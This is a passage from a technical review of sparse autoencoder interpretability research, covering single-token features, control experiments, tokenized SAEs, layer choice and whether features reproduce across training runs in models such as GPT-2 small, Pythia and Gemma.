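The comparison also depends on where the SAE is trained. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained model packs extra concepts into the residual stream but not into its MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and compressing everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, an SAE may be unnecessary for MLP activations but is still needed for the residual stream. The argument would not count against the "king" and royalty features in GPT-2 small, which come from the residual stream. Arora and colleagues, who found that MLP neurons are as sparse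 a basis as SAE features, use neurons to trace how a model computes an answer.

### One neuron and 475 features

Even when an SAE uses MLP activations, its features can relate to the neurons in confusing ways. One researcher studied a two-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters, using an SAE on its second MLP layer. The SAE had 32,768 features, with about 30 active per token. Its reconstruction raised the model's loss by about 25%, compared with 115% for deleting the layer, so the SAE recovered roughly 78% of the loss.

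For each feature, the researcher found the neuron with the largest weight in that feature's direction. Many neurons had the largest weight for only a few features, but neuron 703 had it for 475.

A neuron can have the largest weight in a feature's direction and still contribute very little to it, because the direction may be spread thinly over hundreds of neurons. Neuron 703 therefore doesn't necessarily have 475 meanings, even though it has the largest weight in 475 features. The researcher labelled the roughly 100 of these features that had the largest activations and found them fairly easy to interpret. They included features for "Once upon a time", for verbs ending in "-ing" and for moments of excitement that call for an exclamation mark. Neuron 703 contributed little to their directions. The 50 features that pointed most strongly towards it were harder to interpret.

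That pattern fits the 2023 view that the SAE finds something individual neurons don't show. But it is only one person's impression of about 150 features, and the count would be more informative if reported with the neuron's share of each direction.

The same researcher also ran an accidental control when a bug initially fed the SAE activations from the first MLP layer, although it had been trained on the second. Some features still seemed interpretable, with all of their strongest examples on a token such as a line break in a certain context. This suggests that consistent top examples are weak evidence that an SAE has described the layer it was trained on.

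### Controls for a small-model study

Each of these controls costs little on a model the size of Pythia-70M, where most of them need only one extra SAE:

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Same SAE on a model with shuffled or re-randomized weights | The feature comes from the text and the vocabulary alone |
| The same, with the trained embeddings kept | The concept was already in the word vectors, and later layers added nothing |
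| Trained model with fresh noise for each token | The scoring method rewards features that track nothing |
| SAE with a frozen random decoder | The result depends only on when features fire, so their directions are irrelevant |
| SAE with a frozen random encoder | The dictionary is so large that some random detector would fit |
| Best single neuron, for an SAE on an MLP layer | A neuron already tracks the concept as well as the feature does |
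| Ablation in the trained model | The model doesn't use the feature |

The second row matters most for royalty. Trained word vectors for "king" and "queen" probably have something in common, which random layers could pass on, as the algebra above shows. A royalty feature that appears with trained embeddings but not with random ones reflects learning, but possibly only in the word vectors. A feature that fires on "king" after "The coronation of the" but not after "Stephen" needs information from other tokens. A random attention layer could supply some of that by mixing neighbouring vectors, so the same pair of sentences is worth running through the control.

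The comparison between the trained and random models has to keep everything else the same, including dictionary size, L0, the number of training tokens and the text used for scoring. Shuffling or re-randomizing the trained weights is better than using Pythia's starting weights, because it keeps the weights at their trained scale. Heap and colleagues found that the starting weights gave results further from the trained model's, and they suspect the difference in scale was the reason.

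Before comparing scores, researchers should separate single-token features, identified by the rule of 20 examples or by entropy, from all others, because an overall mean or median can completely hide the difference. They should also choose the best neuron, frozen-encoder unit or SAE feature on one half of the text and score it on the other. Choosing the best of 2,048 neurons or 32,768 random detectors and scoring it on the same passages would inflate its score.

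If a "king" feature also appears in the shuffled model, finding one in the trained model isn't evidence that the trained model represents kings, though it may still do so. Ablation can provide better evidence, for instance if removing the feature from the trained model lowers the scores of "throne" and "crown" after a sentence about a monarch but doesn't change the predictions after a sentence about Stephen King.

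## Single-token features counted and removed across published dictionaries

Single-token features are easy to verify, so they are also the easiest kind to count across whole dictionaries and to delete one at a time. Cho and colleagues did both, using 3.9 million features from published SAEs for six models. The only small model is GPT-2 small, with Bloom's dictionaries. The others are three Gemma models with Google's GemmaScope dictionaries, and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 with LlamaScope dictionaries.

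### The detection rule

For each feature, Cho and colleagues took the top 20 entries in Neuronpedia's record of what activates it. The gap ratio compares the highest activation, v₁, with the next highest, v₂:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 entries that are forms of one word. A feature counts as single-token if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token is a complete word, meaning it begins with the space that marks the start of a word.

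Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on " king", 6 on " King" and 5 on " kings", and 14 of the 20 entries are forms of "king". The gap is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4, the purity is 14/20 = 0.7, and " king" begins with a space, so the feature passes.

This calculation depends on whether the 20 entries are distinct tokens or passages of text, which the definition leaves unclear. If they are passages, the top two will probably both contain " king", with activations of perhaps 10 and 9.8. The gap is then 0.02, and a perfect "king" feature fails. If they are distinct tokens, the gap works as intended, but a purity of 0.6 requires 12 different forms of "king", more than most words have. The example passes only if the gap compares distinct tokens and the purity counts passages. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, also used Neuronpedia's records and took the most active token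 from each sentence, so the same token could appear many times in their lists. The published purities don't show which reading is correct, because they include 0.81 and 0.64, which 20 equally weighted entries can't produce.

The rule misses some single-token features. The definition allows variants, but a feature that responds equally to " king" and " King" has a gap of zero and fails. The rule also doesn't check context, so a feature that fires on "king" only in chess text can pass, and some of the features it finds may be token-in-context features.

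One feature that passed, in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, is close to the royalty example. Its top tokens are "sovereign", "Sovereign", "sovereignty" and "sovereigns", in that order. It fires on about 120 tokens in a million and has a gap of 0.45 and a purity of 0.82. The listed tokens all share a stem, so nothing suggests that the feature would respond to "monarch". Another accepted feature, for "Parks", also has "parking" and "Recreation" among its top tokens.

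### Counts in GPT-2 small

The rule finds 364 single-token features in GPT-2 small. Cho and colleagues report this as 1.48%, but that figure divides a count from 12 layers by the 24,576 features of a single layer. As a share of all 294,912 features, it is 0.12%, or one in 810. The table uses the full total for every threshold:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete word required | Features found | Share of all features | Automatic explanation contains the top token |
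|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 2.43% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 1.43% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 0.12% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.05% | 81% |

The complete-word requirement has by far the largest effect, removing 91% of the features that pass the other two tests at the chosen thresholds. But it has little to do with whether a feature tracks one token, since a feature for the ending "ing" is as much a single-token feature as one for " king".

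The count also depends on which export of Neuronpedia's records the researchers used. The count of 364 features comes from an older export with 20 entries. When they exported the records again and applied the same thresholds to the top 10 entries, they found 164. They say the two counts aren't on a common scale.

Layer 0 contains 331 of the 364 features, or 91%. Layer 1 has 17, and no later layer has more than four. This is mostly expected, because the layer 0 SAE takes its input from the residual stream before the first transformer block, according to Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, so its features cannot depend on context. It is more surprising that only 331 of that layer's 24,576 features pass.

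Two thirds of the single-token features in layer 0 are for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 27% of the other features. Cho and colleagues suggest that rarer tokens have to share features, while the model handles very common words through context. The explanation for rarer tokens is plausible, but the one for common words is hard to apply to layer 0, where the activations contain no context.

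The strict rule that gives the count of 364 probably misses many token features in the later layers. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined the same dictionaries and labelled the first 21 features of layer 8 by hand. They judged nine to be for single tokens, including "told", "example" and "recipe"/"recipes", and several others to be for small groups of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Cho and colleagues count one single-token feature in all of layer 8. A sample of 21 is small, but even if only a quarter of the layer's features were for single tokens, there would be about 6,000 of these. The strict rule also finds none in layer 9, although feature 1216 there seems to respond to "King".

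### Model size and dictionary size

The reported share falls from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. A power law fitted to these points has an exponent of −0.51, so a model with ten times as many parameters would have about a third of the share. Cho and colleagues warn that three points are too few to distinguish this curve from others.

The points also differ in more than model size. The dictionaries have about 32 features per dimension for GPT-2 small, 7 for Gemma-2-2B and 5 for Gemma-2-9B. Bloom used an L1 penalty, while GemmaScope uses JumpReLU. The layer numbers don't match either. *ContextBench* (2025) describes the GemmaScope SAEs as reading the residual stream after a block's MLP layer, so their layer 0 comes after the first block's attention and corresponds to layer 1 in Bloom's numbering. GPT-2's layer 0 therefore has no counterpart in the Gemma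 data. Excluding it leaves 33 single-token features in GPT-2 small, or 0.13% on the same one-layer denominator. The shares for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B are then 0.13%, 0.47% and 0.14%, which do not decline with model size.

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is better controlled, because the language model stays the same. On GPT-2 small, the share of single-token features rose from 0.8% at an expansion factor of 4 to 1.48% at 32. If both figures are percentages of the features in one layer's dictionary, the number of single-token features grew from about 25 to 364, while the dictionary grew only eightfold.

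This need not conflict with the earlier explanation that small dictionaries contain single-token features because they have no room to split them by context. Most of the features that Cho and colleagues count are in layer 0, where there is no context to split by, so a larger dictionary can only give more tokens a feature of their own. In deeper layers, a larger dictionary can also split features by context. Dooms and Wilhelm fed individual tokens to GPT-2 small and found that, at layer 8, small dictionaries had no room for features specific to one or a few tokens, medium ones had features for several tokens, and large ones had features for specific tokens. Features for the most common words split by context. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes a layer 6 dictionary in which separate features respond to "by" in "led by",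 "Directed by", "killed by" and "step-by-step".

### Deleting the features

For the ablation tests, Cho and colleagues picked features by their directions instead of their activations. They compared each feature's direction with the model's embedding vector for every token. A feature qualified if its cosine similarity with the closest token was above 0.2 and the gap between its similarities with the closest and second-closest tokens was among the largest 1% in the layer.

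This rule can select at most 1% of the features in any layer, so it can't measure how common single-token features are. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it selected between 0.92% and 0.99% of features in six of eight SAE designs. These figures are so close to the ceiling that they could hardly have differed much, which weakens Cho and colleagues' conclusion that most designs produce similar numbers of these features. The 0.50% they report for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B matches a count made with this rule, so it isn't comparable with the 1.35% for layer 0 of GPT-2 small.

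To delete feature i, they subtracted its activation times its direction from the residual stream wherever it fired, then let the model continue:

$$a' = a - f_i d_i$$

The effect of deleting a single-token feature was measured as the change in the logit for its token, averaged over all the positions where the feature fired in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens. The controls were other features from the same SAE with similar average activations. A layer counted as significant if deleting its single-token features lowered the logit more than deleting the controls did, after correction for the number of tests.

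The effect was significant in 178 of the 208 layers tested across seven combinations of model and dictionary. The researchers also tested GPT-2 small, which is not among the seven, but only in one layer, where the effect was significant too.

In "The king signed the treaty", the feature fires on "king", and the logit at that position scores the next token. The test therefore measures only whether deleting the feature makes a second "king" less likely to follow immediately. It doesn't measure whether the model becomes worse at predicting "signed", or "throne" later in the passage.

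Alignment could also explain the result, since a feature that points towards the vector for "king" may raise the logit for "king" for that reason alone. Cho and colleagues checked this by comparing single-token features with the most closely aligned of the other features. Removing the single-token features still lowered the logit more in eight of nine layers tested. But close matches were scarce, since nearly every strongly aligned feature was itself a single-token feature. On layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing single-token features lowered the logit by 1.91 on average, compared with 1.32 for the aligned features, so alignment could account for much of the effect there.

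Many of the effects are significant but small. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, the token's logit dropped by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter, which reduces the token's odds by 2% and 23% respectively. The median drop over all layers was only 0.0024, so a minority of features accounts for most of the average. Across all six models, the effect also varied by token type. Deletion changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features but only 13% of content-noun features, the group that includes "king".

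### Early and late layers

On the Gemma models, deleting features did more direct damage in later layers, where fewer layers remain to repair the change and the features lie closer to the output. But deleting early features caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed, which Cho and colleagues measured by using the logit lens to read the token's score at each later layer.

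Some of that difference may come from the number of layers being summed. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has roughly seven times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter, so its total over later layers will be larger even if the damage to each one is the same. Direct damage also doesn't always grow with depth. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest average drop was 1.83 at layer 1 and 0.11 at layer 30.

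### Differences between dictionary families

Cho and colleagues also measured "recovery", which is how often the token's rank among possible next tokens, read at the same layer, stayed within about twice its original value. For example, a token ranked 40th would pass if it fell no lower than about 80th.

| Model and dictionary | Layers with a significant logit drop | Layers where deletion disrupts a later layer | Recovery |
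|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Bloom | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

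Cho and colleagues interpret the unusual results in the LlamaScope rows as redundancy, meaning that other features make up for the missing one. But the median logit drop on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.37, far larger than with any Gemma dictionary. A token can lose that much and keep its rank if it was well ahead of its competitors, so high recovery doesn't require other features to compensate.

No model family in the study had both GemmaScope and LlamaScope dictionaries, so the contrast could come from the language model, the tokenizer, the training text, the dictionary size or the way the SAEs were trained. The same problem affects the finding that single-token features are 46 times as common in GemmaScope as in LlamaScope at 8 to 9 billion parameters. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which seems to be an earlier version of the work, presents this as a difference between SAE objectives.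 The later paper is more cautious about the number and notes that LlamaScope's conversion from TopK to JumpReLU changes the activations the detection rule depends on. The ratio may also be based on very few features, since 0.14% divided by 46 is one feature in a LlamaScope dictionary of 32,768. Under the rule based on directions, the shares are about 0.55% for Gemma-2-9B and 0.27% for Llama-3.1-8B, a twofold difference.

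Comparisons within one language model are more informative. In 627 cases, GemmaScope and BatchTopK dictionaries both had a feature for the same token at the same layer of the same Gemma model. Deleting the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers almost twice as much as deleting the GemmaScope feature. The two had nearly identical recovery rates, but the BatchTopK dictionaries were twice as large. A tighter comparison used dictionaries of equal size on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. There, deleting JumpReLU features changed the token's rank more than deleting TopK features did.

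In the TopK SAEs, the average logit drop fell from 0.152 to 0.036 as k rose from 25 to 100, as would be expected if each feature carries less of the activation when more can fire. In JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 between 14 and 95, the drop stayed at about 0.04. TopK features therefore had a larger effect on logits in most settings, although JumpReLU features affected ranks more.

Deleting a feature aligned with a token usually makes that token at least slightly less likely, but how much the model depends on the feature varies with the dictionary, even for the same token in the same model. The study can't show which part of the training recipe causes this variation. Agreement between dictionaries also varied by type of token. Deletions in GemmaScope and BatchTopK affected a similar number of later layers for 93% of matched code and mathematics tokens, 48% of content words and 29% of function words.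 Someone who deletes a "king" feature should therefore repeat the test with a second dictionary before concluding that the model does or doesn't need it.

### Giving token identity its own table

If token features take up much of a dictionary, one remedy is to represent the token separately. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that SAEs learn so many token features because the last few tokens determine most of an activation, even in deep layers, and because some short sequences are over a million times as common as others. An SAE that minimises its average error will therefore devote many features to common tokens and phrases. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in Bloom's dictionaries mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

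Their tokenized SAE adds a lookup table with one learned vector for each item in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d + T_t$$

T_t is the vector for the current token t, and the encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE. Suppose " king" produces p + c₁ in chess books and p + c₂ in histories. An ordinary SAE has to use features to reconstruct the shared part p every time. In a tokenized SAE, the table can supply p without using any of the sparsity budget, so the features only have to describe the contexts c₁ and c₂.

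Dooms and Wilhelm based each vector's starting value on the activation the model produces for its token with no earlier text. They also gave the table a learning rate up to 100 times that of the rest of the SAE, because each vector changes only when its token occurs.

Tokenized SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 12,288 features and about 300 million training tokens, reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features. They also did better in every layer from 5 to 11 at k = 30, and reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of their features responded strongly to any single token shown alone.

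Part of the gain in reconstruction may come from the table's size. GPT-2 has about 50,000 vocabulary items, so the table contains about four times as many vectors as the dictionary. Neither L0 nor the dictionary size includes these vectors. A comparison with an ordinary SAE with the same number of parameters would be fairer.

There is less evidence about the features themselves. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, where 1 meant a single token and 5 meant deep meaning, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for standard ones. Dooms and Wilhelm call these results preliminary. Some of the new features seem to track concepts, such as one they picked as an example, which responds to "sickness", "injury", "erosion" and "fumes". These words share a meaning but not a spelling. However, in their list of the first 25 or so features in a tokenized TopK SAE, only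 one follows the overall theme of a text (film plots). Most of the others respond to parts of words, pairs of words or short patterns such as a number followed by "feet". Once single tokens are handled separately, the SAE seems to use much of its dictionary for short phrases, so a lookup table alone may not produce a royalty feature.

Other methods encourage features to stay active over longer stretches of text. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves a fifth of the dictionary for high-level features and trains these to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. On Pythia-160M, these features grouped exam questions by subject, while the rest of the dictionary mostly reflected parts of speech. *Beyond Token Scale* trains SAEs on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens, which dilutes the effect of any one word. In a 9-billion-parameter model,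 the share of features that passed the paper's test for high-level concepts rose from 17.2% with BatchTopK to 34.8%. However, features trained this way are less precise about individual words. A royalty feature may stay active on "and" or "was" throughout a story about a queen, so it can detect the topic but not pick out the royal words.

### Choosing a layer

Layer 0 is the obvious place to look for token features in GPT-2 small, but these features are of limited interest because a "king" feature there reflects the vocabulary, not anything the model has computed. They work best as a baseline. If a supposed royalty feature in a later layer separates "monarch" from "Stephen King" no better than a layer 0 feature does, it captures little that the word vectors don't.

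The best layer for finding concept features is less certain. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and compared the tokens that activated each feature with the tokens it promoted. In the first half of each model, the two lists often overlapped, as with a feature that fires on "primary" and promotes "Primary". In the last third, they rarely did, but amplifying the features had clear effects on the output. One late-layer feature promotes "hair" and "hairs", although neither is among the tokens that activate it most. Features from the layers in between scored low on both token overlap and effect on the output.

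Those middle layers are a sensible place to look for a royalty feature, because their features are less closely tied to the current word or the next one. This evidence is indirect, since neither score tests for meaning. *SLAM* (2026) reports that features for word forms in Gemma-2-2B peak by layer 7 and those for syntax and tense around layers 13 and 14. It examined only layers 2 to 14, so the syntax and tense features could peak after layer 14.

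SAE researchers usually use deeper layers. According to *ScopeSAE* (2026), studies of a single layer usually choose one about three quarters of the way through the model, while methods that use several layers search from one quarter to three quarters. In GPT-2 small, this range is layers 3 to 9 in Bloom's numbering. Layers 6 to 8 are a reasonable starting point because Minegishi and colleagues found that word meanings separate better from about the sixth layer on, and the two most promising royalty features, 3906 and 15063, are in layers 6 and 8.

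Feature 15063 is known mainly by the tokens it promotes. It needs particular care because it is two thirds of the way through the model, about where output features became common in Gemma. A late feature that promotes royal words could fire on the words just before a royal word, such as "heir to the", instead of on "queen" or "monarch" themselves. Testing it on both kinds of text would show which it does.

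Pythia-70M has only six blocks, so early, middle and late may be one or two blocks apart, and percentages from a 26-layer model are a poor guide. Training SAEs on a model this small takes little enough compute to train one after every block, with the same dictionary size and L0, and run the royalty probes on all six.

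## Repeated training: do the same features return with another seed, data sample or dictionary size?

SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same activations can produce a different dictionary. A feature that appears in both runs seems less likely to be an accident of one run. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Smith's intuition is that a feature can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two runs should rarely produce the same wrong feature. This assumes that errors in the two runs are independent.

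### How to match features

The features in a dictionary have no meaningful order, so comparing two dictionaries requires a matching rule. The simplest rule pairs each feature in the first dictionary with the feature in the second whose direction is most similar. Most recent studies count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

A stricter rule pairs features one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose one run has separate features for "king" and "King", and another has a single feature for both. Under the looser rule, both may match the single feature, but under the stricter rule one of them has to pair with something else. The choice of rule usually matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both on GPT-2 small and got nearly identical sets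 of matched features.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, but the two directions can still be about 45° apart. In the earlier absorption example, the royalty direction p and the merged "queen" direction (p + c)/√2 have a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.707. They would count as a match, although one can fire on every royal word and the other fires only on "queen".

The alternative is to run both SAEs on the same text and correlate their features' activations. This takes more compute, but it compares how the features behave. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the two measures agreed well for features with similar directions.

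### Early evidence for recurring features

Smith counted more than 600 features in Pythia-70M by applying the first rule to two separately trained dictionaries. He spent about two minutes on each of the 70 features with the closest matches, then looked at features with poor matches. Features with lower similarity tended to look more polysemantic, and most of those with very low similarity were dead or nearly dead, with fewer than ten activations. Exceptions included a feature that affected only the prediction after "rom", as in "romberg".

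Smith expected the layer to have 8,000 to 16,000 learnable features, so he never meant the 600 as a complete list. He later added that dictionaries trained on more data contained more features that were meaningful but had no match. One dictionary had found features that another had missed, so a feature without a match isn't necessarily meaningless.

In a harder test, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different random seeds and an SAE on each. The two models' neurons don't correspond, so comparing feature directions would have been meaningless, and they correlated feature activations instead. The median correlation between a feature and its closest counterpart in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. If two rare features were either on or off and fired equally often, a correlation of 0.72 would mean that each was active about 72% of the times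 the other was.

Bricken and colleagues took this as a sign that features exist in some sense beyond individual models. The result makes it unlikely that most features are accidents of one run. But both models learned from the same kind of text, so features that closely track the text would recur even if the models used them differently.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the SAE's random starting weights. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the features of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this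 test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell more slowly as the number of runs grew, so a tenth or twentieth run would probably have left many features unmatched.

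Many of these features were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 in the detection test. The feature matched to it in the second SAE fired on fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

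Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size on GPT-2 small and found a match for 94% of features, which looks incompatible with these figures. But they used standard L1 SAEs, compared only directions, and allowed several features to share a match. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 training than with TopK.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the effect of design on a single layer of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 features throughout. For each feature, they measured how often a match appeared in other runs:

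| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Standard L1 | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.7% |

The standard SAEs were the most reproducible, even compared with a TopK SAE that explained the same 86% of the variance, although they used almost three times as many active features. Their features are not necessarily more accurate, because the L1 penalty pushes every run towards the same compromises, including absorption. Different runs can therefore learn the same distorted feature.

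The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. On one layer of Pythia-160M, Gerasimov and colleagues saw the share of features that almost never recurred rise from 6% to 47% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, but on an earlier layer of the same model, that share fell from 14% to 5%.

### What the unstable features are

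Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 TopK SAEs in their main experiment, enough to estimate a recurrence rate for each feature. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

Unstable features, which almost never recurred, were active less than half as often as stable ones and mostly responded to spelling. Automatic explanations used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features, as in "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", compared with 11% of stable features. Stable features ranged from single words to broader groups, such as words related to peace and calmness. Removing unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because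 they fired less often.

As a group, the unstable features covered nearly the same part of activation space in every run, so they aren't just noise. Two arrows at right angles can describe any point on a sheet of paper, and they still can if you rotate them together. Similarly, if the data don't favour one set of features, each run may learn a different set.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial concepts, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. An unstable feature can therefore describe something the model represents, in a region that can be divided into features in more than one way. The researchers don't claim this explains every unstable feature.

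### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Some disagreement comes from stopping too early. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. With BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, using 5 million instead of 500 million lowered the loss recovered by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. The features were much further from their final form. These are the shares that met the same strict test that Paulo and Belrose used:

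| Training vectors | Pythia-160M, standard | Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B, standard | Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 24% | 2% | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 29% | 8% | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 32% | 15% | 47% | 29% |

Even at 5 million, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for two thirds of the BatchTopK features on Gemma-2-2B. But agreement on a partner is weak evidence that the features are the same. In one poorly aligned pair from standard SAEs, the small run's feature responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to LaTeX and other mathematical formatting.

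The study has no second 500-million run from another seed, so it doesn't show how much agreement was possible. The small runs and the reference may also have shared their starting weights, because two of the three example pairs occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise. If the weights were shared, runs from independent seeds would probably agree less than the table suggests.

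More data doesn't remove the problem completely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of features that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability rose with training at a k of 64 or 128 but stayed near zero at 256. Researchers who want to interpret individual features therefore shouldn't stop training when loss recovered levels off, though longer training may not make up for an unsuitable k.

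### Making runs agree

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, trace part of the instability to the freedom of a feature's encoder weights to differ from its direction. They score each feature by the dot product of the two. In ordinary SAEs, many features score near 1 and many others near 0. Features with higher scores tended to have closer matches in other dictionaries (correlation 0.65) and somewhat better automatic explanations (0.32).

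Their method forces the score to be exactly 1. If a is a freely trained vector and d is the feature's direction, the encoder weights are

$$w = a + \frac{1 - a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d$$

Multiplying both sides by d confirms that w·d = 1. The encoder can still tilt away from d to reduce confusion with other features, which fully tied weights don't allow. In experiments, this method almost eliminated dead features on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. It also made separately trained dictionaries more alike, but the evidence for this comes only from Gemma-2-2B.

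The constraint does not prevent absorption. In the earlier example, the absorbing royalty feature has direction p and encoder weights p − c, so its score is (p − c)·p = 1. The "queen" feature has direction (p + c)/√2 and can use encoder weights √2c, so its score can also be 1. Two aligned SAEs could therefore learn an identical royalty feature that never activates on "queen".

Another approach is to keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Automatic explanations of its features scored higher on average (0.85 against 0.82), but the SAE did slightly worse on two tests that remove features to change a classifier's behaviour.

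### Do larger dictionaries keep the features of smaller ones?

Leask and colleagues asked whether an SAE could find "canonical units", a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the unmatched features to the smallest dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%, so that dictionary was incomplete.

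To test whether features could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. This "meta-SAE" described each direction as a combination of about four parts from a list of 2,304. A feature for Einstein split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given only the explanations of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled features in ordinary dictionaries of similar size. The researchers concluded that no single dictionary size gives the right units, and that the choice of size should depend on the task.

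Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of basic directions, called atoms, and ask what a dictionary too small to hold them all would learn. They draw an analogy with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", but to describe a tree without a sidewalk they would have to add a word such as "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" therefore work better across many situations.

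The theory predicts that a small dictionary will recover the most common atoms and that larger dictionaries will keep them and add rarer ones. If p_i is how often atom i is present, a dictionary of m features is guaranteed to recover it when

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_{(j)}$$

The sum is over the frequencies of all atoms except the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The proof also requires the right L0 and enough text in which each atom appears without the others.

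Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the shared portion was at most 15%.

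Seventy percent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so these results are little evidence about the other 98%. They are compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between large dictionaries, where a large share of the features are rare.

### Whether this conflicts with feature splitting

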